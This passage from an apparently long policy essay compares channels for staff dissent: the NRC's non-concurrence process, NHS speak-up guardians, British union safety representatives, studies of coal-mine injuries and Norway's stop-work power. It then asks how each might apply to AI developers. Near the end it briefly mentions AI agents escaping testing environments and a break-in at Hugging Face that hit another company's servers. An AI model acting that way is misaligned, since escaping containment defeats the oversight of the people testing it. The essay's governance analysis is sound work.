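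Suppose an engineer thinks the NRC was wrong to let a plant run for two months with a broken backup generator. She normally has to discuss it with managers before filing. In her filing, she ranks the colleagues she would like on the review panel, which normally has three members, one of them from her list. A senior manager or adviser, normally from a different office, chairs the panel, and no member may have authority over her. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her so that it can't answer a different question, and then writes a report.

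That report isn't binding. The head of the office that took the disputed position, or a deputy, usually makes the decision. The engineer then has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. There is no second panel and no further appeal. The agency aims to decide within 135 working days and to finish an appeal within 77. With the 15 days for filing, the whole process can take 227 working days, or more than ten months, even if the agency meets those targets. The rules allow faster action when safety requires it, but an AI developer would need a much quicker process to settle a dispute about a release.

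The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* criticises the panels because a dissenter's single nominee is always outnumbered by the other two members, though those two can be persuaded. The same group's *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two panels that upheld staff objections. Staff complained that the NRC had dismissed safety concerns about the Columbia nuclear plant, and that it had penalised the Cooper plant for things that broke no rule. The Cooper case shows that dissenters don't always want more caution.

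The process also leaves a record, which the NRC can publish in full if both the dissenter and management agree. A September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a request for the non-concurrences NRC staff had filed, among questions about the agency's sweeping revision of its rules. If an AI researcher objects in a meeting and nobody writes it down, Congress has no such record to request.

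### Did the dissenters suffer for it?

The NRC's enforcement office studied staff views of the agency's two formal routes for raising concerns, and NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains most of the results. In 2015, about 62% of employees said they would be willing to use one of the routes. About 15% said they would not, and 82% of those feared negative consequences. Roughly a third of all staff thought that using the routes harmed a career, and about half didn't know.

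The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although it barely changed after 2009. The formal routes can't have contributed much to the rise, since few people use them.

There is little direct evidence about users. Some who answered the enforcement office's anonymous surveys said they had received worse appraisals or managers had excluded them from work activities. The NRC blacked out the percentages. Lochbaum obtained the missing page and worked out, in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), that about nine people who had filed differing opinions answered the 2013 survey. Everyone who answered in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent.

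The NRC's inspector general had looked for better evidence in 2010 by checking the appraisals of people who filed non-concurrences. Several received a lower score in the next rating period, but the inspector general could not establish that the filing was the reason. Comparing them with similar colleagues who had not filed would have helped. Overall, the evidence suggests that a carefully written procedure with an outside chair and a right of appeal doesn't remove the fear of retaliation, and it may not prevent retaliation either. In June 2025 an outside group, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), held a workshop where former commissioners and others discussed how to improve the process.

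### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England employs about 1.5 million people, mostly in local organisations called trusts that run hospitals and other services. The lawyer Robert Francis led a public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, where patients had suffered while warnings went unheeded. In February 2015 his second review, *Freedom to Speak Up*, found that many NHS staff who raised concerns were ignored or mistreated. He recommended that every trust appoint someone staff could approach for help. From October 2016 each trust had to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, and a small National Guardian's Office trained and supported the guardians.

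A nurse who thinks her ward is dangerously short of staff can tell a guardian. The guardian thanks her, asks what she wants to happen, takes the concern to a manager who can act on it, and checks later whether she has suffered for raising it. The guardian can also go to the chief executive and report patterns to the board, but can't order more staff for the ward, overrule a manager or stop a dismissal.

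Guardians are only partly independent by the ombuds association's standards. Most are employees of the trust whose managers they may have to challenge, and the trust decides how much time and money they get. They also keep records of cases, which makes national figures possible but means staff get less confidentiality than they would from an ombudsperson.

The figures below come from the National Guardian's Office.

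| Year to March | Cases | Raised anonymously | Person reported harm for speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,087 | 18% | 5% |
| 2021 | 20,388 | 12% | 3% |
| 2024 | 32,167 | About 10% | 4% |

The total rose again to roughly 38,000 the following year. The fall in anonymous cases is encouraging, because people who give their names presumably trust the guardian more. The low rate of harm is less reassuring, because a guardian often records a case soon after the person speaks up, before a manager has had time to write a bad appraisal or refuse a promotion. The ECI surveys, in which nearly half of reporters described retaliation, asked people about it afterwards. Because there were so many more cases, a rate of 4% in 2024 also meant nearly 1,300 people, compared with about 350 in 2018.

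Guardians mostly hear about how colleagues treat one another. The share of cases involving patient safety or the quality of care fell from 32% in the year to March 2018 to 19% in the year to March 2024, although the number of such cases more than doubled. Aled Jones and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts closely for *The implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS acute and mental health trusts in England*. They also found that complaints about bullying took up much of the guardians' time. Some guardians did the job full-time, while others had no protected time and fitted it around another post. Those with the least time could do little except respond to individual cases, so they had less chance to find out why staff on a particular ward never contacted them.

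In July 2025 the government agreed to close the National Guardian's Office, as Penny Dash had recommended after reviewing the many bodies responsible for patient safety. The local guardians would stay, and the office's national work would move to NHS England, which oversees the service. The government had already decided to abolish NHS England and merge it into the health department. Dash had a fair point that the NHS has too many overlapping safety bodies and that listening to staff is every manager's job. But a guardian in conflict with her own chief executive could turn to the National Guardian's Office for support. NHS England and the health department are also responsible for hospitals' budgets and waiting lists, so they have more reason than the office did to want concerns kept quiet.

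### More trust or more trouble?

A rise in cases brought to guardians, like a rise in airline safety reports, may mean that staff are more willing to speak up or that they have more to report.

Millstone had the same problem, but its records give some evidence of whether reports rose because workers trusted the company more or because the plant had become more dangerous. Its concerns office received 96 concerns in 1996 and 199 in 1997. Allegations to the NRC about the plant went from 71 to 74, the most for any US nuclear site in 1997. The company's share of the combined total therefore rose from 57% to 73%, which suggests that workers had become readier to trust it. If the only change had been greater danger, one would expect a larger rise in allegations to the NRC as well. The company also confirmed about 55% of the concerns from each year, so the additional ones were not mostly trivial.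 These are still weak tests, since Millstone was encouraging people to report and finding old faults at the same time.

The NHS's annual staff survey is the best check on its guardians, and it also reaches staff who have never met one. In both 2021 and 2024, about 62% of staff said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. Only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. The number of cases brought to guardians rose by more than half over roughly the same period, but a general growth in trust is unlikely to explain the rise, because the share of staff who felt safe to speak up barely changed. More staff may have learned that guardians exist, or had more to complain about. The survey doesn't show that guardians failed, because confidence might have fallen without them, particularly after the pandemic.

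### Guardians without an order

Guardians are cheap enough to put in every trust, and a frightened nurse can reach one the same day. Regulators could not repeat the NRC's approach to Millstone at every hospital. Carrying out the order took a team of consultants, repeated NRC inspections and a concerns office of 25 people for a single site, and all three reactors happened to be shut already. An NHS regulator can hardly keep a hospital closed for two years while its managers learn to respond to staff concerns.

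Millstone's owner had known since 1991 what was wrong with its concerns office, but fixed it only when the NRC made a restart depend on it. By then, each month of delay cost millions of dollars in replacement electricity. In the English health service, a trust that ignores its guardian faces a critical report to its board and perhaps a worse inspection rating. The guardian can protect a nurse by keeping her name confidential or by warning a manager that a planned transfer would look like punishment, but cannot stop the manager from going ahead anyway.

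The NRC's power was also useless for years, because the agency let Millstone run while receiving dozens of allegations annually. The US government showed that it can delay a product when it held up the release of some AI models in 2026, but it is not known to have asked, before allowing a release, whether the people who tested the model felt free to object.

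## Elected safety representatives and joint committees: the measured effects

A guardian in an English hospital mostly waits for a worried nurse to contact her, but a safety representative can inspect the ward even if no one has complained. Many countries have had such representatives for decades, and researchers have compared injuries at workplaces with and without them. These studies are the best statistical evidence on collective channels, though their results are less clear than unions and governments have sometimes claimed.

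### Britain's rules of 1977

Under the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, a union that the employer recognises can appoint safety representatives from among the employees. The union doesn't have to hold an election, and the employer can't veto its choice. Where practicable, representatives should have worked for the employer for two years or have two years' experience of similar work.

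Representatives can investigate hazards, accidents and colleagues' complaints. With written notice, they can inspect the workplace every three months, or sooner if working conditions have changed substantially. They can also inspect after a serious accident. The employer must help them talk to staff in private and must pay them for the time they need, including time for reasonable training. If the employer refuses the time or the pay, representatives can complain to a tribunal. Another law makes it unfair to dismiss them for carrying out the role.

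The employer must also give representatives the information they need. It can withhold some things, such as details about an individual or material it gathered for a lawsuit. It can also withhold information whose disclosure would seriously damage the business, unless the damage would come from what the information shows about health and safety. A chemical company can therefore keep a valuable recipe secret, but it can't withhold a report that a solvent harms its staff just because the report is embarrassing.

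If two representatives ask for a safety committee in writing, the employer must set one up within three months. The regulations don't oblige managers to follow the committee's advice, and they don't give representatives the power to stop work. The regulator has no seat on the committee, whereas the aviation regulator does have one when airlines and unions jointly review safety reports.

### The claim that union committees halve injuries

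Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 survey to compare injury rates at 432 private manufacturing sites in Britain. They sorted the sites into eight arrangements by who dealt with health and safety, and allowed for size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey. The table gives both sets of estimates for four of the eight arrangements, in injuries per 1,000 employees.

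| Who dealt with health and safety | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| A safety committee, with all staff members chosen by unions | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| A safety committee, with some staff members chosen by unions | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| A safety committee, with no staff members chosen by unions | 5.7 | 4.1 |

British safety authorities cited the fall from 10.6 to 4.9 in policy documents, and *The Union Effect*, a report by the TUC, Britain's federation of unions, used it as evidence that unions make work safer. But even the original estimates are better evidence for the effect of committees than for the effect of unions. Committees without any union-chosen members did almost as well as those with only union-chosen members, and the result for mixed committees was not statistically significant.

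Nichols and colleagues replicated the study but could not tell exactly how the first team had sorted some of the sites, so their sample differed slightly. Most of the effect disappeared, and neither of the two main findings remained significant. They blamed the original design, which used 42 variables to explain injuries at 432 sites. Some industries had fewer than five sites, so moving one or two could change the result.

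When they used broader categories, they estimated 3.4 injuries per 1,000 employees under management alone and 2.9 under any joint arrangement. This difference of about 15% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a similar survey from 1998, the difference was only 0.7 on a base of 16.3, which could easily be due to chance. They also cite a study of all industries in that survey, which found *more* reported injuries and illnesses where workers had unions and joint arrangements.

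### Why a safer site can look worse

Workers have more reason to form a union where the work is dangerous. Suppose two factories each have 1,000 employees. One handles molten metal and would have 40 injuries a year without safety representatives. The other packs biscuits and has 20. The metalworkers join a union, and its representatives reduce injuries at their factory to 30 a year. A researcher who compares the two factories finds 50% more injuries at the one with the union, even though the representatives prevented 10 a year.

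Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, concluded from the 1998 survey that unions tend to organise in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. Nichols and colleagues criticise the study's unusual statistics and its use of only a fraction of the available cases. Even when researchers compare metalworks only with other metalworks, a survey may not record that one of them has older furnaces.

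Differences in reporting cause another error. Suppose two sites would each have 200 injuries a year, 20 of them severe, but representatives at one site cut both figures by a quarter. Staff at both sites report every severe injury, because such injuries are too obvious to hide. Staff with representatives to protect them report 80% of their minor injuries, while staff at the other site report 50%. The site with representatives then records 123 injuries and the other records 110, even though the site with representatives had 50 fewer.

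| | With representatives | Without representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries, all reported | 15 | 20 |
| Minor injuries that happen | 135 | 180 |
| Minor injuries that staff report | 108 | 90 |
| Total reported | 123 | 110 |

The safer site reports 12% more injuries. Only the severe ones show that it is safer.

Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for the first error in the 1998 data by replacing each site's actual arrangement with a statistical prediction of it, based partly on average pay. They estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with joint arrangements and 36 without, a significant difference. But both rates are far above the 16 per 1,000 that the survey recorded for manufacturing as a whole. Pay is also a doubtful basis for the correction, because employers may pay more for dangerous work. The researchers concluded only that employers should not leave safety to management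 alone, which seems about as much as the British surveys can support.

### Deaths and serious injuries in American coal mines

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) dealt with the reporting problem by separating injuries that are hard to hide from those that are easy to hide. It covered 2,645 underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Data on injuries and hours worked came from the federal mine safety agency, and data on which mines were unionised came from the Department of Energy. The main model compared injuries per hour worked in unionised and non-unionised mines, controlling for factors including each mine's size, age, productivity, district, and past injuries and penalties.

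| Type of injury | Estimated difference at union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries, such as amputations, fractures and burns, including deaths | About 24% fewer |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as those from repeated movements | 35% more |

The estimate for deaths is imprecise because only 353 miners died in the 18 years. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 83% fewer deaths, compared with 14% to 32% fewer for traumatic injuries.

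Differences in reporting are the most likely reason minor injuries show the opposite pattern. A miner who fears for his job may not report a sore shoulder. A union might protect him when he reports it, or encourage him to claim for a doubtful injury. Either would raise the number of reported injuries at union mines without making them more dangerous. Across the four results, union mines also look better the harder an injury is to hide, as this explanation predicts.

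Morantz could not rule out that her estimates overstate the benefit of unions, which would happen if the owners who spend least on safety are also the best at keeping unions out. Most researchers think that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case her estimates understate the benefit. One check is to follow the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period. Deaths were 62% lower while these mines had a union, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, which could be chance. She gives this check little weight because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption at around the same time, such as a new owner or a sudden fall in production. That is a fair reason, but it leaves her finding on traumatic injuries resting on comparisons between different mines.

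The benefit also depended on the size of the mine and the period. Among the largest quarter of mines, traumatic injuries were 30% lower in those with a union, but they were not clearly lower in the smaller half. The difference was small before 1999 and more than 30% afterwards. Morantz thinks the most promising explanation is that the miners' union needed many years to train its safety committees. If so, a new staff committee at an AI developer may also need time before it works well.

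*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) tracked accident rates at American manufacturing plants before and after staff voted on whether to unionise. Rates were fairly stable before the vote and then trended downward, so the fall is unlikely to be just a return to normal after an unusually bad year. Rates fell whether or not the union won, so the campaign itself may have pushed managers to act.

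### The right to halt dangerous work in Norway

The American miners' national agreement with the operators let their safety committees close a hazardous section of a mine in extreme cases. Norwegian law gives safety delegates in every industry a similar power. According to *Safety Representative*, a guide from the Norwegian labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, every workplace must normally have a delegate, though those with fewer than five employees can agree on a different arrangement. Delegates serve for two years. Their colleagues elect them, or the local unions choose them under set rules.

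A delegate can halt work if she believes it puts employees' lives or health in immediate danger and nothing else will avert the danger. She may stop only as much work as necessary. If people are working on a roof without fall protection, she can call them down, but she can't stop the carpenters indoors. She can also halt demolition that might release asbestos, because even a short exposure may cause illness years later. She can't halt work that would harm people only after long exposure.

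A safety representative who stops work must tell the employer at once what she has stopped and why. Work can resume if they agree on a solution. Otherwise, either can call in the inspectorate, and work must then wait for its decision. Neither the employer nor the senior delegate who coordinates the representatives can overrule her.

The delegate doesn't have to pay for the employer's losses, even if she overestimated the danger. This protection makes the power to stop work much easier to use. Without it, a delegate who was only 70% sure that scaffolding was unsafe would be risking her savings to protect her colleagues if the halt cost the builder £50,000. She may still be liable if she stopped work for some other purpose, such as protesting against a reorganisation that endangered nobody.

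*Partner for arbeidsmiljø* (Torvatn, Forseth and Andersen, 2007) reports that 21% of the Norwegian delegates surveyed had halted work at some point. The true share is probably lower, because the most active delegates were the most likely to answer. A 2015 study cited in *Kartlegging av verneombudenes arbeid* (Andersen, Bråten and Huseby, 2025) found that 31% of delegates in construction had halted work within two years.

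Delegates seem careful in using their power to halt work. Torvatn and colleagues found that delegates tried to limit how long a halt lasted and how many people it affected, and that the inspectorate seldom heard about halts because the two sides usually settled the matter themselves. In three companies the researchers studied closely, some delegates annoyed colleagues and supervisors at the time, but nobody reported later reprisals. Two of the three companies were unusually good at safety, so reprisals may be more common elsewhere.

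A halt changes a decision at once, which few of the channels at AI developers can do. But the Norwegian studies don't measure how many injuries halts prevent. The job of delegate also carries little prestige. Employers find it hard to recruit people for it, and 20% of delegates in the 2007 survey felt like hostages to decisions they had helped to make.

### When the danger is to other people

The British and Norwegian rules protect employees from the hazards of their own work. If the unions at Google DeepMind won recognition, they could appoint representatives under the 1977 regulations, who could investigate exhaustion before a launch or the effect on testers of reading violent material all day. Google would have to consult them about how new technology in the office might affect employees' health, but not about a model that could help someone make a virus. A Norwegian delegate could halt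 the release of that model only if it put her colleagues in immediate danger.

British law goes further by making it unfair to dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In a 1999 case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public. A DeepMind researcher who refused to release a model might use the same argument, but she would find it hard to show that she reasonably believed the danger was imminent if the attack she feared might not happen until next year, if at all.

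AI staff also have less personal incentive than miners to elect a vigilant representative. A loose roof can kill the miners who work under it, whereas an AI researcher bears only a tiny part of the risk that a release creates for the world. Product staff might therefore elect someone who would never object, unless the developer let only its safety testers vote.

Such a representative could have a version of the Norwegian power to halt work. A halt would stop the release itself, whereas the right to refuse work on moral grounds, which the DeepMind organisers demanded, would let an employee step aside while others finished the job. The company and its staff would have to agree in advance what justified a halt, such as the lack of a test required by the company's safety framework. They would also need an outside body to settle disputes quickly, because AI has no equivalent of the Norwegian inspectorate.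 If 20 representatives each used the power mistakenly once every ten years, the company would face two mistaken halts a year. It would lose six days a year if the outside body settled each dispute within three days, but it would probably abolish the power if each took two months.

It would be much harder to find out whether the arrangement worked at AI developers than in mines. Morantz based her estimate for deaths on about 11,000 mine-years (a mine-year is one mine observed for one year). Five AI developers would need about 2,200 years to provide as many company-years. The worst harms might also never have happened before, so there would be no past rate to compare with.

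Researchers could count smaller failures instead, such as skipped tests or agents that escape from a testing environment. But if they relied on staff reports, the companies where people felt safest reporting problems would again look worst. They would need to count failures that, like amputations, come to light whether or not an employee reports them. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such failure, because it hit another company's servers. Outside auditors could find others by checking whether a sample of releases had undergone the required tests.

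A large developer could run an experiment by picking 20 of its 40 product teams at random, giving each an elected safety representative, and having auditors count the missing required tests in all 40. Random selection would prevent the most dangerous projects from ending up mainly in one group, and the audits would not depend on anyone's willingness to complain. The count would still not show whether the required tests could detect a catastrophic danger.
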